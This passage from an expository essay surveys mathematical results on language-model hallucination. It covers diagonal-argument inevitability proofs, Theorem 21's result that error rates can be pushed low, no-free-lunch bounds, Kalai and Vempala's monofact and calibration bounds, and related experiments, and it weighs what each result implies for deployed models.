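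They also use a wider definition of hallucination than the formal one. They count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the task is too complex for the model, because the model has not really carried out the task.

The largest gap in the argument is that the fixed computation time applies to one pass through the network, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before its answer has made 10,000 passes. Reasoning models routinely write out such working, which researchers call a chain of thought.

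Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, though they call their view intuitive and leave the analysis to later work. Their first reason is that each pass is as limited as before, and a single step of the task may be too complex for one pass. But a long calculation can consist of very simple steps. A processor can do only simple operations, and it solves hard problems by doing many of them in sequence.

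Mathematical work on transformers, much of it older than the objection, supports this reply. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without intermediate steps, how many operations a transformer can do in sequence depends on its fixed number of layers. With $T$ intermediate tokens, the number rises to $T$. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the gain is small if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length, but that if it grows polynomially, transformers of a certain type can solve exactly the problems in P. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on the chain, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

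These theorems concern what some transformer could do with the right internal settings, which training may not find. Some also assume unlimited numerical precision. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that real models store numbers with a fixed number of digits and therefore cannot simulate every Turing machine. But intermediate steps also help in practice. The same paper cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with six billion parameters solved 20.6 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2 per cent when trained to give only the answer.

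Sikka and Sikka's second reason is much stronger. Models have a limited token budget, and some tasks need far more tokens than it allows. For example, there are about a trillion 40-character strings that use only two letters, and no deployed model can write them all out. But this limit depends on the budget, and a model that can run code does not have to use a token for every step of a calculation. Sikka and Sikka accept that their result is about individual models and that several models working together can do more.

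Letting a model reason longer or run code does not remove its errors on the halting problem, because the model and its tools together are still a computer program. This system could run a given program for a billion steps to see whether it stops, but a program still running after that might stop at the next step or never.

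## How errors can be infinitely many and still improbable

Mohsin and colleagues prove that each model errs infinitely often on some function, and they write that the failures are "not just rare edge cases". But their proof contains no probabilities, so it cannot show whether the errors are rare. Suzuki and colleagues reject the step from "infinitely many" to "frequent". The second half of their paper's full title is "The 'innate' inevitability of hallucinations cannot explain practical LLM issues".

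### The probability of an infinite tail

Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues considers a single model whose training states are numbered in order. It shows that there is a function for which state $k$ gets $s_k$ and every later input wrong. That state has seen correct answers only to the $k$ inputs before $s_k$.

How much this matters depends on how often the later inputs arrive. Suppose that $s_i$ has probability $2^{-(i+1)}$, a distribution that Suzuki uses in the slides for a talk on the paper. Half of all questions are then $s_0$, a quarter are $s_1$, an eighth are $s_2$, and so on. The inputs on which state $k$ must fail have a total probability of

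$$\sum_{i=k}^{\infty} 2^{-(i+1)} = 2^{-k}.$$

After 20 examples, the state is right about at most 20 inputs and wrong about infinitely many, but the guaranteed errors affect only about one question in a million (1 in 1,048,576).

The decline can be much slower. In the right-hand column below, $s_i$ has probability $1/((i+1)(i+2))$, so the guaranteed errors of state $k$ have total probability $1/(k+1)$.

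| Examples seen | Guaranteed error rate, fast decline | Guaranteed error rate, slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.0001% |

The guaranteed error rate falls towards zero for every fixed input distribution. The probabilities of all inputs add up to one, so the total probability of the inputs after the first $k$ approaches zero as $k$ grows.

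These figures are lower bounds on the error rate, because the model may make other mistakes. If state 20 no longer answers $s_0$ correctly, it gets at least half of all questions wrong, and the theorem does not rule that out. A model that stores its examples makes no such mistakes, so with the fast decline its error rate after $k$ examples is exactly $2^{-k}$.

The diagonal theorem of Suzuki and colleagues, in which every model makes errors on a single function, works the same way, but here $k$ is the model's position in a list of all models. If models are ordered by the length of their shortest programs, and inputs by their own length, a model's guaranteed errors begin at inputs about as long as its shortest program. For a model whose shortest program is a gigabyte, those inputs are roughly 1.7 billion characters long, using 26 letters and a space.

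### An error rate below any target

This shows only that one kind of hostile function forces few errors in practice. Theorem 21 of Suzuki and colleagues shows that no function can force every model to err often, at least when the models have enough good training data.

Their term for the error rate is "hallucination probability", and statisticians also call it the 0–1 risk. The theorem makes two assumptions about the training data:

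- The training inputs are independent draws from $\mu$, the same distribution that later supplies the users' questions.
- Every training input comes with an acceptable output.

Under these assumptions, there is a training procedure that can push the error rate below any target, whatever the ground truth and whatever the input distribution. In symbols, let $A$ be the training procedure, $F$ the ground truth and $T$ a random set of $m$ training examples. Then

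$$\exists A\ \forall \mu\ \forall \varepsilon, \delta > 0\ \exists \bar m\ \forall F\ \forall m \geq \bar m:\quad \Pr_T\left[\mathrm{err}(A(T)) < \varepsilon\right] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

The number $\delta$ allows for an unrepresentative sample, since $m$ random draws could all produce the same question. The only condition on $F$ is that every input has at least one acceptable output.

Errors can be improbable even when the ground truth is the function on which every model errs infinitely often, or the halting problem. This is because a look-up table can hold any finite part of any function, and for a given distribution some finite set of inputs has nearly all the probability.

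For such functions, though, the theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the answers in the training data are correct. No program can answer every halting question correctly, so the answers have to come from somewhere else, and the theorem takes them as given. Suzuki and colleagues concede that error-free data is a strong assumption in practice, but add that the argument essentially still works if the most common answer to each input in the data is acceptable. The learner would then need more data, because it would have to see each input several times to find out which answer is most common.

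### The proof and its price

The training procedure in the proof is a rote memoriser like the one that can learn any parts catalogue, except that it returns the empty string when it receives a question that it hasn't stored. To reach an error rate below $\varepsilon$, the argument gives up on some inputs and makes sure that the memoriser has seen all the others:

1. Choose a length $n$ such that inputs longer than $n$ have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon/2$, and give up on those.
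2. Let $K$ be the number of strings of length $n$ or less. Give up on the rarest of these too, as many as possible while their total probability stays below $\varepsilon/2$. Each remaining string then has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/(2K)$. If the rarest remaining string were rarer than that, it could have joined the abandoned ones.
3. The chance that $m$ random examples all miss a particular remaining string is at most $(1-\varepsilon/(2K))^m$, which is no more than $e^{-m\varepsilon/(2K)}$. The chance that they miss at least one remaining string is at most $K$ times as large.
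4. Choose $m$ large enough to bring this last figure below $\delta$. The memoriser can then err only on the inputs that the argument gave up on, and their total probability is less than $\varepsilon$.

Proposition 26 in the paper's appendix gives a sufficient number of examples. Let $|\Sigma|$ be the number of symbols in the alphabet and $\tau$ the share of inputs longer than $n$. The number is

$$\bar m = \left\lceil \frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{\tau}\, \ln \frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{2\tau} \right\rceil.$$

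The printed formula has $|\Sigma^*|$ in place of $|\Sigma|$. This must be a misprint, because $\Sigma^*$, the set of all strings, is infinite. The proof and Suzuki's slides both use $|\Sigma|$.

If an alphabet has 26 letters and a space, and 1 per cent of inputs are longer than 10 characters, then $27^{11}$ is about $5.6 \times 10^{15}$, the logarithm is about 40, and the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{19}$ examples. This many examples bring the error rate below 2 per cent with a probability of at least 98 per cent. One percentage point allows for the long inputs and the other for the rare short ones, so a stricter target would require a greater length $n$.

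The formula overstates the number of examples required because it uses $27^{11}$ as an upper limit on the number of short strings. The exact number is about $2.1 \times 10^{14}$, which reduces the requirement to about $8 \times 10^{17}$ examples. Training corpora usually contain trillions of tokens, according to Xu and colleagues. Even the lower requirement is about 80,000 times ten trillion.

Ten characters are also too few for most questions. Suzuki and colleagues use "What is language?" as a sample input, and it has 17. Raising the limit to 17 characters increases the formula's result to about $4 \times 10^{29}$, even with an alphabet that has no question mark.

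The memoriser does much better when few different questions occur. If customers of the parts manufacturer ask only about its 40,000 parts, and about each equally often, the expected error rate falls to 1 per cent after the memoriser has seen about 184,000 random questions with correct answers. That number is modest because the inputs come from a short list, which a general chatbot does not have.

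### Why a better algorithm is not enough

In the worst case, no learning algorithm can manage with far less data than a rote memoriser, even though a rote memoriser learns nothing about a question from the answers to similar ones. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem in statistical learning theory.

Suppose somebody writes down 2,000 questions and chooses the answer to each one at random from $p$ possibilities. A learner sees at most 1,000 of the questions with their answers, and then has to answer questions drawn from the whole 2,000, each equally likely. At least half of them are new to it. Since the answers are random, the examples contain no information about the new questions, and any learner gets each of these right with probability $1/p$. Its expected error rate is therefore at least

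$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{p}\right),$$

which is 25 per cent for yes-or-no questions and close to 50 per cent when there are many possible answers. This is an average over all the ways of choosing the answers, so for every learner there must be at least one particular set of answers on which it does this badly or worse.

The same argument works for any number of examples. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that for every training procedure and training set size, some ground truth and input distribution give an expected error rate of at least 50 per cent. In such a case, the trained model has at least a one in three chance of an error rate of at least 25 per cent.

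The no-free-lunch theorem is consistent with Theorem 21 because the two results fix the input distribution and the number of examples in a different order. Theorem 21 fixes the distribution first, and some number of examples is then enough for it. The no-free-lunch theorem fixes the number of examples first and then spreads the distribution over at least twice as many inputs, so no single number is enough for every distribution.

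Knowing something about how long the inputs are removes this obstacle. If an engineer knows that at least 99 per cent of inputs have 10 characters or fewer, and has a similar guarantee for each higher percentage, the engineer can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. Suzuki and colleagues consider such knowledge easy to get because it requires no information about grammar or meaning.

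The number remains enormous, however. They prove that with no knowledge beyond the lengths, any training procedure needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. For 27 symbols and a limit of 10 characters for 99 per cent of inputs, even the best procedure can be stuck at an expected error rate of about one half after $10^{14}$ examples. (The published theorem is too strong by a factor of two, because its proof requires at least twice as many inputs as examples. The figure here allows for that.)

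Suzuki and colleagues deny that real language models need so much data. They conclude that a useful guarantee requires assumptions about language, and that without them a model can do no better in the worst case than the rote memoriser. In the slides, Suzuki describes the worst-case analysis as too pessimistic for typical situations.

Assuming that a function follows a simple rule can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn it. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, gives 14159 + 26535 as a sum that a model should be able to do without having seen it. A learner that only memorises has to see all ten billion sums of two numbers below 100,000. A learner that considers only a few simple rules of arithmetic may need just a handful of examples, as with the enumerating model that identified $n^2$ after three. But if the true function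 is not among its rules, the learner will get most sums wrong even though it fits the examples it has seen.

The difficulty is finding assumptions that are both true of language and precise enough for a proof. Suzuki and colleagues say that real language satisfies no mathematically convenient assumption. The theory therefore provides a guarantee that holds for any language but requires an impossible amount of data, and it does not yet provide a practical guarantee. These theorems leave the success of current models on many ordinary questions largely unexplained, but that is not evidence that the models fail.

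### No errors and few errors

Xu and colleagues discuss low error rates in an appendix, where they compare their result with "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. PAC learning requires an error rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the same amount of data must be enough for every input distribution. They note that the class of all computable functions is not learnable in this sense, which fits the no-free-lunch theorem. Theorem 21 avoids this problem because the amount of data may depend on the distribution.

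Xu and colleagues then argue that PAC learning doesn't answer their "fundamental question", which is whether training can remove every error. They are right, because a procedure might reach an error rate of one in a billion for every function and still never reach zero. By the same reasoning, proving that zero is impossible doesn't settle whether a low error rate is possible. Their statement is, as they say, more relevant to their question, but a company choosing a chatbot usually wants to know whether the error rate can be low.

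Suzuki and colleagues accept that one cannot decide mathematically whether a small probability of error is tolerable. They appeal instead to engineering practice, particularly Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, a foundation of data compression.

Recording 1,000 coin tosses in full takes 1,000 bits. But if the coin lands heads only 10 per cent of the time, it will almost certainly produce at most 130 heads, and about 550 bits are enough to give every such sequence its own code. Almost all of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences then have no code, but one of them occurs in only about one in a thousand recordings. Shannon proved that for long enough sequences, the number of bits per toss can be as close as one likes to a limit called the entropy (here about 0.47), while the probability of getting a sequence without a code stays below any chosen level.

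Engineers who use such codes care about the probability of a failure, not the number of sequences that would cause one. The comparison supports Suzuki and colleagues on this point. It gives less reason to regard a language model's errors as harmless, because a compression program can detect a sequence for which it has no code and store it in full, whereas a user who receives a fluent false answer gets no signal that the model has failed. The rote memoriser does signal failure, by returning an empty string when it has no memorised answer, but ordinary language models often produce a plausible answer instead.

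### From the theorem to a deployed model

Theorem 21 shows that errors can be inevitable without being frequent. A rote memoriser can make infinitely many errors and still have a low error rate. This holds even for the most adversarial ground truth, so it doesn't depend on favourable assumptions about language.

The theorem does not show that any deployed model has a low error rate. It shows only that a suitable combination of data and algorithm exists, and nobody would use the only algorithm in the proof for a chatbot. Real training data contains false statements, and it comes largely from documents people wrote for other purposes, not from a random sample of future users' questions.

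Suzuki and colleagues also conclude that where hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the inevitability that follows from diagonal arguments. Suzuki adds, in a set of slides, that "we should simply continue improving the dataset and algorithm".

The first part is fair as a reply to Xu and colleagues. But "the data or the algorithm" covers almost everything that can go wrong with a model, including a data shortage that nobody could ever fix. Suzuki and colleagues say that their conclusion holds whether or not anyone could realistically prepare the required combination. Knowing that the obstacle is statistical and not computational does little to help a developer who needs $10^{19}$ examples. The advice to keep improving may still be good, but it needs evidence that improvement is practical, which the theorem does not provide.

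Bowen Xu disputes the assumption that training examples and users' questions come from the same source, which he calls the "Closed World assumption". He agrees that errors can become rare when this assumption holds. Outside that setting, a system has to cope with tasks that nobody specified in advance and with a future that may not resemble the past. Xu argues that no amount of past experience can guarantee correct answers there, so errors of generalisation are inevitable. Suzuki and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorem and also ignore changes over time in what counts as a correct answer.

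This is a serious limit on Theorem 21, but it still does not follow that errors are frequent. Bowen Xu shows only that nobody can guarantee success in an open world. How often a model fails there depends on how much the questions change, and the manufacturer can find that out only by looking at the questions customers send.

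## Lower bounds on the error rate for facts that cannot be inferred

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower bound on the error rate for facts with no pattern behind them, and this bound can be estimated from a model's training data. Neither the diagonal theorems nor the no-free-lunch theorem provides such an estimate. The diagonal theorems guarantee errors that may be too rare to notice, and the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees frequent errors only for an unfavourable choice of questions and answers.

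Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Their example of an arbitrary fact comes from a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't seen the post can't work out whether this is true. That 572 is less than 120,523 is a systematic fact, because anyone who knows how numbers work can see it.

A base model learns to predict text, and people then use it to write text. This leads to errors about arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch. New posts about lunch appear all the time, so a model that predicts well has to give some probability to lunch posts it has never seen. When the same model writes a new lunch post, the post is almost certain to be false.

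### Counting the facts seen once

The missing mass is the probability that the next true statement drawn from the source is one that the training data did not contain. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If each of $n$ documents states one fact, the Good-Turing estimate is

$$\widehat{MF} = \frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{n}.$$

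Suppose that a collection of one million lunch posts contains 200,000 facts that appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next post contains a new fact is then 20 per cent. If we remove one post at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that its fact appears in none of the remaining posts. The next post from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed post, so its fact is about as likely to be new.

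Kalai and Vempala call facts that appear exactly once in the training data "monofacts". The fraction of training observations that are monofacts is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of the facts absent from the training data. When the number of observations $n$ is large, this estimate is close to the true missing mass, whatever the probabilities of the individual facts.

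### The bound

The second ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. For a language model, all statements that the model produces with the same probability form one group. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as of real text. Miscalibration is the smallest share of the output, from 0 to 1, that would have to move to other groups to make every group match.

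Calibration is a much weaker property than accuracy. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability is perfectly calibrated but nearly always wrong. To be both calibrated and never wrong, a model could reproduce the true probabilities exactly, but it cannot learn them from any finite sample of arbitrary facts.

Let $g(H)$ be the probability that the model produces a false statement. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

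$$g(H) \geq \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Mis}$ is the miscalibration, and $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the facts are monofacts, the miscalibration is 5 per cent, $\eta$ is 1 per cent, and there are a million documents and a million false statements for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.03 and 0.62 percentage points, so the model hallucinates in at least 14.3 per cent of its output. With 10,000 documents, the last term grows to 6.2 points and the lower bound drops below 9 per cent.

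The proof has three steps:

1. In real text, the statements absent from the training data have a total probability equal to the missing mass. A calibrated model has to give them nearly the same total. It could give them less only by grouping some of them with statements it has seen, and the unseen statements are so numerous that this makes little difference. Miscalibration can reduce the total by at most $\mathrm{Mis}$.
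2. The model cannot tell which unseen statements are true. Since nearly all are false, nearly all of this probability falls on false statements.
3. The Good-Turing estimate replaces the missing mass, which nobody knows.

Kalai and Vempala describe an almost calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact estimate, so no general proof could raise the bound much. The model repeats known facts most of the time, but at a rate equal to that estimate, it picks an unseen statement at random instead.

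Despite its title, the paper warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. A model that only repeats its training sentences never hallucinates. In the example, such a model's miscalibration would be about 20 per cent, so the bound would fall to zero.

### Which facts meet the assumptions

The theorem describes a simplified world:

- The model writes without a prompt.
- The training documents are independent draws from a source that never changes.
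- Each document contains at most one fact, and everything in the training data is true.
- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- After training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and the model has no reason to expect any of them more often than another.

Some of these conditions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, where false training text, for instance, would normally add errors. Kalai and Vempala admit that other departures from these conditions could help the model, such as, possibly, documents with several facts.

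The last condition makes the facts impossible to guess. If Alexa Wilkins eats at Salumeria every Tuesday, a model that has seen a few of her posts can predict the next one. A relaxed version of the theorem allows the most likely unseen statement to be $r$ times as likely as the average one, but multiplies an error term by $r$. When many people have regular habits, $r$ becomes so large that the bound is useless.

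Lunch posts by people with varied tastes fit the conditions fairly well, as do unremarkable details in the minutes of public meetings and the birthdays of private people whom the training data mentions once, perhaps in an obituary. References to published articles fit badly, although invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. An article usually appears in several indexes and on its authors' web pages and CVs, so few articles are monofacts. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically necessary, and suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

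The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent draws. If the parts manufacturer adds its complete catalogue to the training data and each of the 40,000 entries appears exactly once, the estimate for the catalogue is 100 per cent, even though nothing is missing. Developers also routinely remove duplicates from training data, which Kalai and Vempala cite as one reason why monofacts can be common even in a corpus as large as the web. But reducing fifty copies of a fact to one creates a monofact without increasing the missing mass, so a monofact count taken after deduplication can greatly overstate the minimum rate of hallucination.

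### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to cover prompts and the answer "I don't know", and derive it from a more general inequality. They argue that a model that can write only valid text could also judge whether a given text is valid, so writing without errors must be hard if judging validity is hard.

We start with a model without prompts. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid strings, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ their sizes. Real text has the distribution $p$ and contains no errors. The base model produces string $x$ with probability $\hat p(x)$, so its error rate is $\mathrm{err} = \hat p(\mathcal{E})$.

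Kalai and colleagues then set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from real text, and the other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. The base model serves as the judge: it accepts a string if $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejects it otherwise. The share of test strings that it misjudges is $\mathrm{err_{iiv}}$. The result is

$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2\,\mathrm{err_{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

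The term $\delta$ is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that the judge accepts.

The proof deals separately with the two ways in which the judge can go wrong.

The judge accepts an error only if the model produces it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, so every accepted error adds at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err_{iiv}}$.

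**It rejects a valid string.** Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of rejected strings. They make up $p(\mathcal{B})$ of real text and so add $p(\mathcal{B})/2$ to $\mathrm{err_{iiv}}$. The model produces strings from $\mathcal{B}$ with probability at least $p(\mathcal{B}) - \delta$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of these strings are valid, and each has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The remaining probability, at least $p(\mathcal{B}) - \delta - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, belongs to errors.

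Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

With birthdays, a judge might memorise the training data and reject every other date. If 20 per cent of the true statements are unseen, the judge wrongly rejects them. Only half the test strings are true, so these mistakes make up 10 per cent of the test. Doubling this gives 20 per cent, the same as the missing mass. Accepting some unseen dates at random would not help on average, because the judge has no information about which date is right.

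With prompts, the inequality replaces $|\mathcal{V}|$ with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ with the smallest number of wrong answers. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If a question asks which of 12 standard thread diameters a part has, 11 answers are wrong, so the correction is 2/11, or about 18 points, which reduces a bound of 20 per cent to about 2 per cent.

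For random facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\mathrm{err} \geq \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{w} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number $N$ of training examples, and $w$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The paper's introduction gives a simpler version, in which a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts if 20 per cent of them appear once. With a $\delta$ of 5 per cent, the full formula lowers that guaranteed minimum to 13 per cent for a hundred million training examples and to below 3 per cent for one million.

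### Why the bound applies to base models

The inequality holds for any model, but it guarantees errors only if $\delta$ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises the log loss, a penalty that rises as the model gives less probability to text that people wrote. Suppose that the strings above the threshold make up 80 per cent of real text but only 70 per cent of the model's output. Multiplying the model's probabilities for those strings by a number slightly above one, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would reduce the loss at a rate of exactly $\delta$. If the model is flexible enough to allow this adjustment, training will usually have made it by the end.

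Further training has aims other than calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that the base model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often it was right, and that the match became worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues accordingly write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A chatbot can make fewer errors than the bound requires of a calibrated model if its $\delta$ is large enough. One way to do this is to say "I don't know" more often. (Kalai and colleagues blame benchmark scoring for how much chatbots still guess.) The bound therefore gives no minimum error rate for a deployed product, even if its developer knows the singleton rate exactly.

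### Novelty in place of calibration

To answer whether giving up calibration is enough, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace it with what they call the innovation rate, $g(U)$, the probability that the model produces a statement absent from its training data. A developer can estimate this rate by generating text and checking it against the training data, without knowing how often each fact occurs in the world.

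Their argument is short. Suppose there are at most $K$ true statements and $|U|$ unseen ones. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with a probability of at most $K/|U|$. On average, then, at most that share of the model's new statements is true. It follows that with probability at least $1-\eta$,

$$g(H) \geq g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right).$$

A model that produces new statements 15 per cent of the time hallucinates at least 14.85 per cent of the time if one unseen statement in 10,000 can be true and $\eta$ is 1 per cent.

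In this setting, losing calibration lowers the error rate only if the model also produces fewer new statements. A larger corpus does not lower it by itself either. Kalai and Vempala's weaker bound assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but not that they are equally frequent. Its error term grows with the corpus and eventually makes the bound uninformative. Das and Srivastava's bound needs no stronger assumption and does not depend on the size of the corpus.

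The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that new statements are almost all false and that the model cannot tell which are true. A model that writes a correct sum it has never seen is innovating without hallucinating, and the theorem does not cover it. The link between the hallucination rate and the missing mass is also weak. Without further assumptions, Das and Srivastava can guarantee only that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the missing mass divided by $K+1$. With a million true statements, that bound is less than a millionth of the missing mass.

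They also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. One human judge and four language models assessed whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share they rejected correlated closely with the innovation rate. But whether a text reads like a review depends mostly on its fluency, so the experiment is weak evidence about false facts.

### Changing the number of monofacts

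Miao and Kearns (2026) tested the original bound more directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They used facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. Their models were bigrams, which generate each item from only the one before it. Such a model can start with a real actor and film and then attach another film's genre.

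The experiment controlled the share of monofacts by repeating some facts many more times than others, using a family of heavily skewed distributions. Each model trained on 10,000 examples and then generated 10,000 statements. As the monofact share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

The slope of one half is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the monofact share. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the model and the data. Their results support the direction of the effect more than any formula for predicting a particular model's error rate.

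They then introduced miscalibration by repeating a small part of the training data, sometimes as little as 5 per cent. The extra copies make a model overconfident about the repeated examples. Repeating everything equally would not do this in a bigram model, because the probabilities would stay the same. In language models fine-tuned on biographical text, the method reduced hallucination by up to 40 per cent without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. This is good evidence that calibration and truthfulness can conflict, and a reason to doubt that developers should always remove duplicates.

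Fewer monofacts may have a cost, however. The missing mass includes true statements that nobody has discovered yet. In Kalai and Vempala's world a model almost never finds one, because it cannot tell a promising guess from a random one. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, add a "frontier" of candidates that the evidence makes plausible without settling. Each candidate is true with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the expected ratio of discoveries to false candidates lies between

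$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

If every candidate has a one in ten chance of being true, the model produces nine false candidates for each discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on discovery that rise with the monofact share. Suppose the monofact share is 20 per cent, miscalibration is 5 per cent, the chance is again one in ten, and half of the model's new statements are frontier candidates. Then between 0.75 and 2.5 per cent of its output should be discoveries, ignoring the small sampling terms.

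Researchers trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with specified properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a desired pattern of gene regulation. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched an answer in a test set more recent than the model's original training data. More monofacts consistently led to more discoveries, whether the models had more or less room to reason. The diversity of the training data did not explain this effect, but the effect weakened when repeated training worsened calibration. A developer who removes monofacts to reduce hallucination may therefore also lose correct new ideas, at least in fields where the evidence narrows the possibilities.

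### When the model has seen every fact

Missing mass cannot explain errors about facts that the training data contains several times, such as references to published articles. Kalai and Vempala suspected that limited capacity causes these errors, and Guo and Li (2026) examine this cause in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They assume that the training data is perfect and contains every fact, so any statement not in the data counts as false. The model only has to give each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1.

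Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores for facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution for false statements. If facts are random and very rare among plausible statements, storing $n$ of them takes about

$$n \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) \text{ bits}$$

at the least. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how sharply the scores for facts differ from the scores for false statements. For a system that accepts every fact and also accepts a share $\varepsilon$ of false statements, it equals $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$.

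| Share of false statements accepted | Bits per fact | Memory for a billion facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.8 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 1.7 gigabytes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 2.5 gigabytes |

Each halving of the false acceptances requires one more bit per fact. In the limit where facts are vanishingly rare, no finite number of bits per fact can eliminate false acceptances.

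Guo and Li prove that under log loss, a model with too little memory does best by giving high confidence to all the facts and exactly the same high confidence to some false statements, rather than by forgetting some facts or giving uncertain scores. They observed this tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in larger models fine-tuned on invented identification numbers and on real book ISBNs.

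The theorem does not show how much memory a particular model has for a given set of facts. Storing the manufacturer's 40,000 parts would take only about 100 kilobytes, even at one false acceptance in a million. Guo and Li argue that the memory available for random facts is much smaller than a model's total size suggests, because training prioritizes language and reasoning. That is plausible, but the actual limit has to be measured by experiment. Storing the facts in an external database removes the limit.

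Nor is $\varepsilon$ an error rate for users, since the assistant misleads only those customers who enter a part number that it wrongly accepts.

### Birthdays, spelling and sums

For a base model, whether the missing-mass bounds apply depends on the kind of question.

| Question | Do the bounds require errors? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Birthdays of people whom the training data rarely mentions | Yes, if enough of them appear once | No pattern reveals the date |
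| Einstein's birthday | No | The training data contains it many times |
| Titles of published articles | Barely | Most titles appear several times, though capacity may be a problem |
| Spelling of common words | No | The training data contains plenty of examples |
| Sums of two numbers | No | A rule gives the answer to sums the model has never seen |

Models can still get questions marked "no" in the table wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. A token such as "EEP" contains several letters, which makes counting harder until the model writes them out. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and found the one D. The necessary information was available, so a better method was enough to correct the error.

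The classification inequality also covers such cases, but the minimum error rate depends on the type of model. Kalai and colleagues use the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, so its input is "out of" in both cases and it cannot determine whether "her" or "his" should follow. If the two beginnings are equally common, it errs at least half the time. A model whose input also includes the first word does not have this limit.

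Many requests combine the two kinds of fact. A short biography needs correct grammar and a correct age, which follow from rules, and a correct date of birth, which does not. Kalai and Vempala point out that a new inequality and a new book title may both be absent from everything ever written, yet people know they can work out the inequality but not the title. They think language models may be able to learn this distinction, and a model that had learned it could identify which details to leave out.

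## The trade-off between avoiding false outputs and covering the true ones

A model that leaves out every doubtful detail makes fewer false statements, but it probably also leaves out some true ones. Theorists study this trade-off in a setting called generation in the limit, where a generator receives only true examples and has to produce new ones.

### Learning from true examples only

The setting is a game between a generator and an adversary. Both have the same list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one as the source and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The generator receives no labelled false examples and no feedback on whether its own outputs were right.

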